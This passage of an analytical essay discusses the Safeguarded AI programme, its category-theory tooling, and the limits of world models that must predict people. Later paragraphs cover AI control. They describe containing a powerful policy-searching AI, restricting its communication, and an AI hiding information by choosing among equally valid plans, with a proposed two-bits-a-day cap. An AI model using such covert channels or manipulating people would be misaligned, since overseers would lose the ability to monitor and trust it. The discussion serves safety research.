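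Capucci's description of the programme is similarly practical. In a comment under *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (Baez 2025), he wrote that "we are doing next-gen control theory", by which he meant using machine learning to manage safety-critical processes. He said the category theorists were contributing a toolkit for building models from parts and verifying them. He added that most of the ingredients already existed, and that the main novelty was using them all together. Baez thought the reason for using category theory was that software based on general mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify.

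Baez had decided not to take part. He usually avoids work connected with AI, although his mathematics for combining models of epidemics had helped to inspire DOTS. He was glad that the money was going to safety rather than more powerful AI, but he worried that the same flexible mathematics could serve other purposes.

By November 2025 the programme had become smaller. Baez reported in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), on his blog Azimuth, that Dalrymple had recently changed the plan. Many teams had been designing formalisms, and Myers was supposed to integrate them all, which Baez thought would have been a huge job. Now all but a few of the teams were separate from the main project and free to do whatever they wanted. The main project would concentrate on three things:

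- a "categorical core", which is software that lets people program with concepts from category theory
- DOTS
- example applications, including one by Jade Master on coloured Petri nets, which are diagrams of how resources move and change

Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" by September 2026 on how the whole arrangement works. Baez was not part of the project and apologised for any mistakes in his account.

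The change bears on the hopeful claim. A common framework would have been most impressive if it had absorbed more than twenty independently designed formalisms. The narrower project starts from one framework and tests it on examples, which is easier and may be more useful. Baez also stressed that the aim was to build a way to specify jobs for an AI and verify that it did them correctly, not to build an AI. If this works, it will be good evidence that category theory helps people describe complicated systems, but it won't show how an agent should reason about a world that contains that agent.

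### When people respond to the model

An embedded agent's surroundings include people who react to it, so one can object that a useful world model must include both the AI and those people, which would bring self-reference back. The objection is especially strong here because Dalrymple wants people to be able to read the model. Suppose the model of the town's water supply predicts that residents will not water their gardens on Sunday. A resident who reads this and dislikes being predicted can turn on the sprinkler. Like the mapmaker's builders, the residents can make any definite prediction false.

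Dalrymple has a good reply, which is to avoid predicting human decisions. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* says that the model should be highly uncertain about them, giving wide ranges instead of probabilities. If the model allows for any amount of watering up to the capacity of the pipes, no resident can prove it wrong by reading it and then acting differently. This resembles the answer for the contrary agent in Scott's domains, "somewhere between 0 and 1", which is consistent because it rules out so little.

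How much is lost this way depends on the task. Suppose that the town's residents can use at most 40 million litres a day, whatever they decide, and usually use 32 million. A policy that always keeps 40 million litres available is safe, but 8 million litres usually go unused. In Wentworth's traffic map example, suppose there are 1,000 drivers and two roads, and a road jams if more than 600 drivers take it. If drivers may respond to the map in any way, the model has to allow for all 1,000 taking the same road, so no recommendation can be proved to prevent a jam. A guarantee requires assuming that at least 400 drivers will take each road, which is a prediction about how people respond to the map.

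Wide uncertainty about people has another purpose in the plan. Dalrymple wants to penalise a policy for making the world diverge from how it would have gone without powerful AI. By itself, this penalty would favour policies that control people so that they do exactly what the modellers expected. He argues that if the model is uncertain enough about what people would have done, the best way to limit the greatest possible divergence is to leave people alone.

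Under the same post, a commenter questioned whether this could work. Anything useful an AI does will have countless small effects on people's lives, and the commenter did not see how the rule could allow these while forbidding propaganda. Someone else, who admitted to not answering the question directly, replied that the AI might have little need to persuade people if governments had already agreed to follow its plans. The objection seems sound as far as it goes. To separate harmful influence from harmless side effects, the modellers need some account of what influence is, and treating all human behaviour as equally possible doesn't provide one.

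Dalrymple hoped that a mathematical notion of boundaries would help. Writing on LessWrong as davidad, he explains that a person's boundary belongs to a simplified causal model rather than to physical space. In this model, the outside world affects the person only in ordinary ways, such as through the senses. Something violates the boundary if it makes the model predict worse than one that allows other kinds of influence. Damaging someone's ears with a loud noise would violate the boundary, but talking to them normally would not. He admits that advertising is a weak point, because people are already used to forms of advertising that are pretty bad for them.

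He therefore also proposes to limit what the most capable systems may say. He mentions the option of forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. As an example of valuable work that would still be possible, he describes a robot that installs solar panels without harming animals and talks to people only by following "a highly structured script". He would also like to limit hidden messages. If four plans meet the specification, an AI can send two bits of information by choosing among them. He suggests that a limit of about two bits a day might be acceptable.

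Such a limit makes it hard to smuggle out an argument or a computer program, but it doesn't remove self-reference, since the contrary agent needs only one bit. The plan is protected because its model never has to predict that bit.

These restrictions considerably limit the method's usefulness. Dalrymple says on the same page that the most likely failure is paralysis, in which the AI does nothing because no action meets the specification. He thinks people can specify tasks like installing solar panels without causing this, but allows that such tasks may not end the period of acute danger, which was the plan's original purpose. He also thinks general-purpose chatbots above a certain capability will not be safe until someone solves the more ambitious problem of aligning an AI's values. The method is therefore least suited to an AI that advises, teaches or negotiates, because such an AI is useful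 only through how people respond to it.

The powerful AI that searches for policies in this plan is also an embedded agent. It runs on a real computer, may be able to reason about itself, and has people and a checker in its surroundings. Dalrymple plans to contain it. In an interview that Baez quotes, he says the programme is for a "critical period in the middle", when AI systems are too powerful for people to use freely but not too intelligent to contain. During that period, engineers may be able to manage without a theory of embedded agency, but they would need another reason to trust an AI that they could no longer contain.
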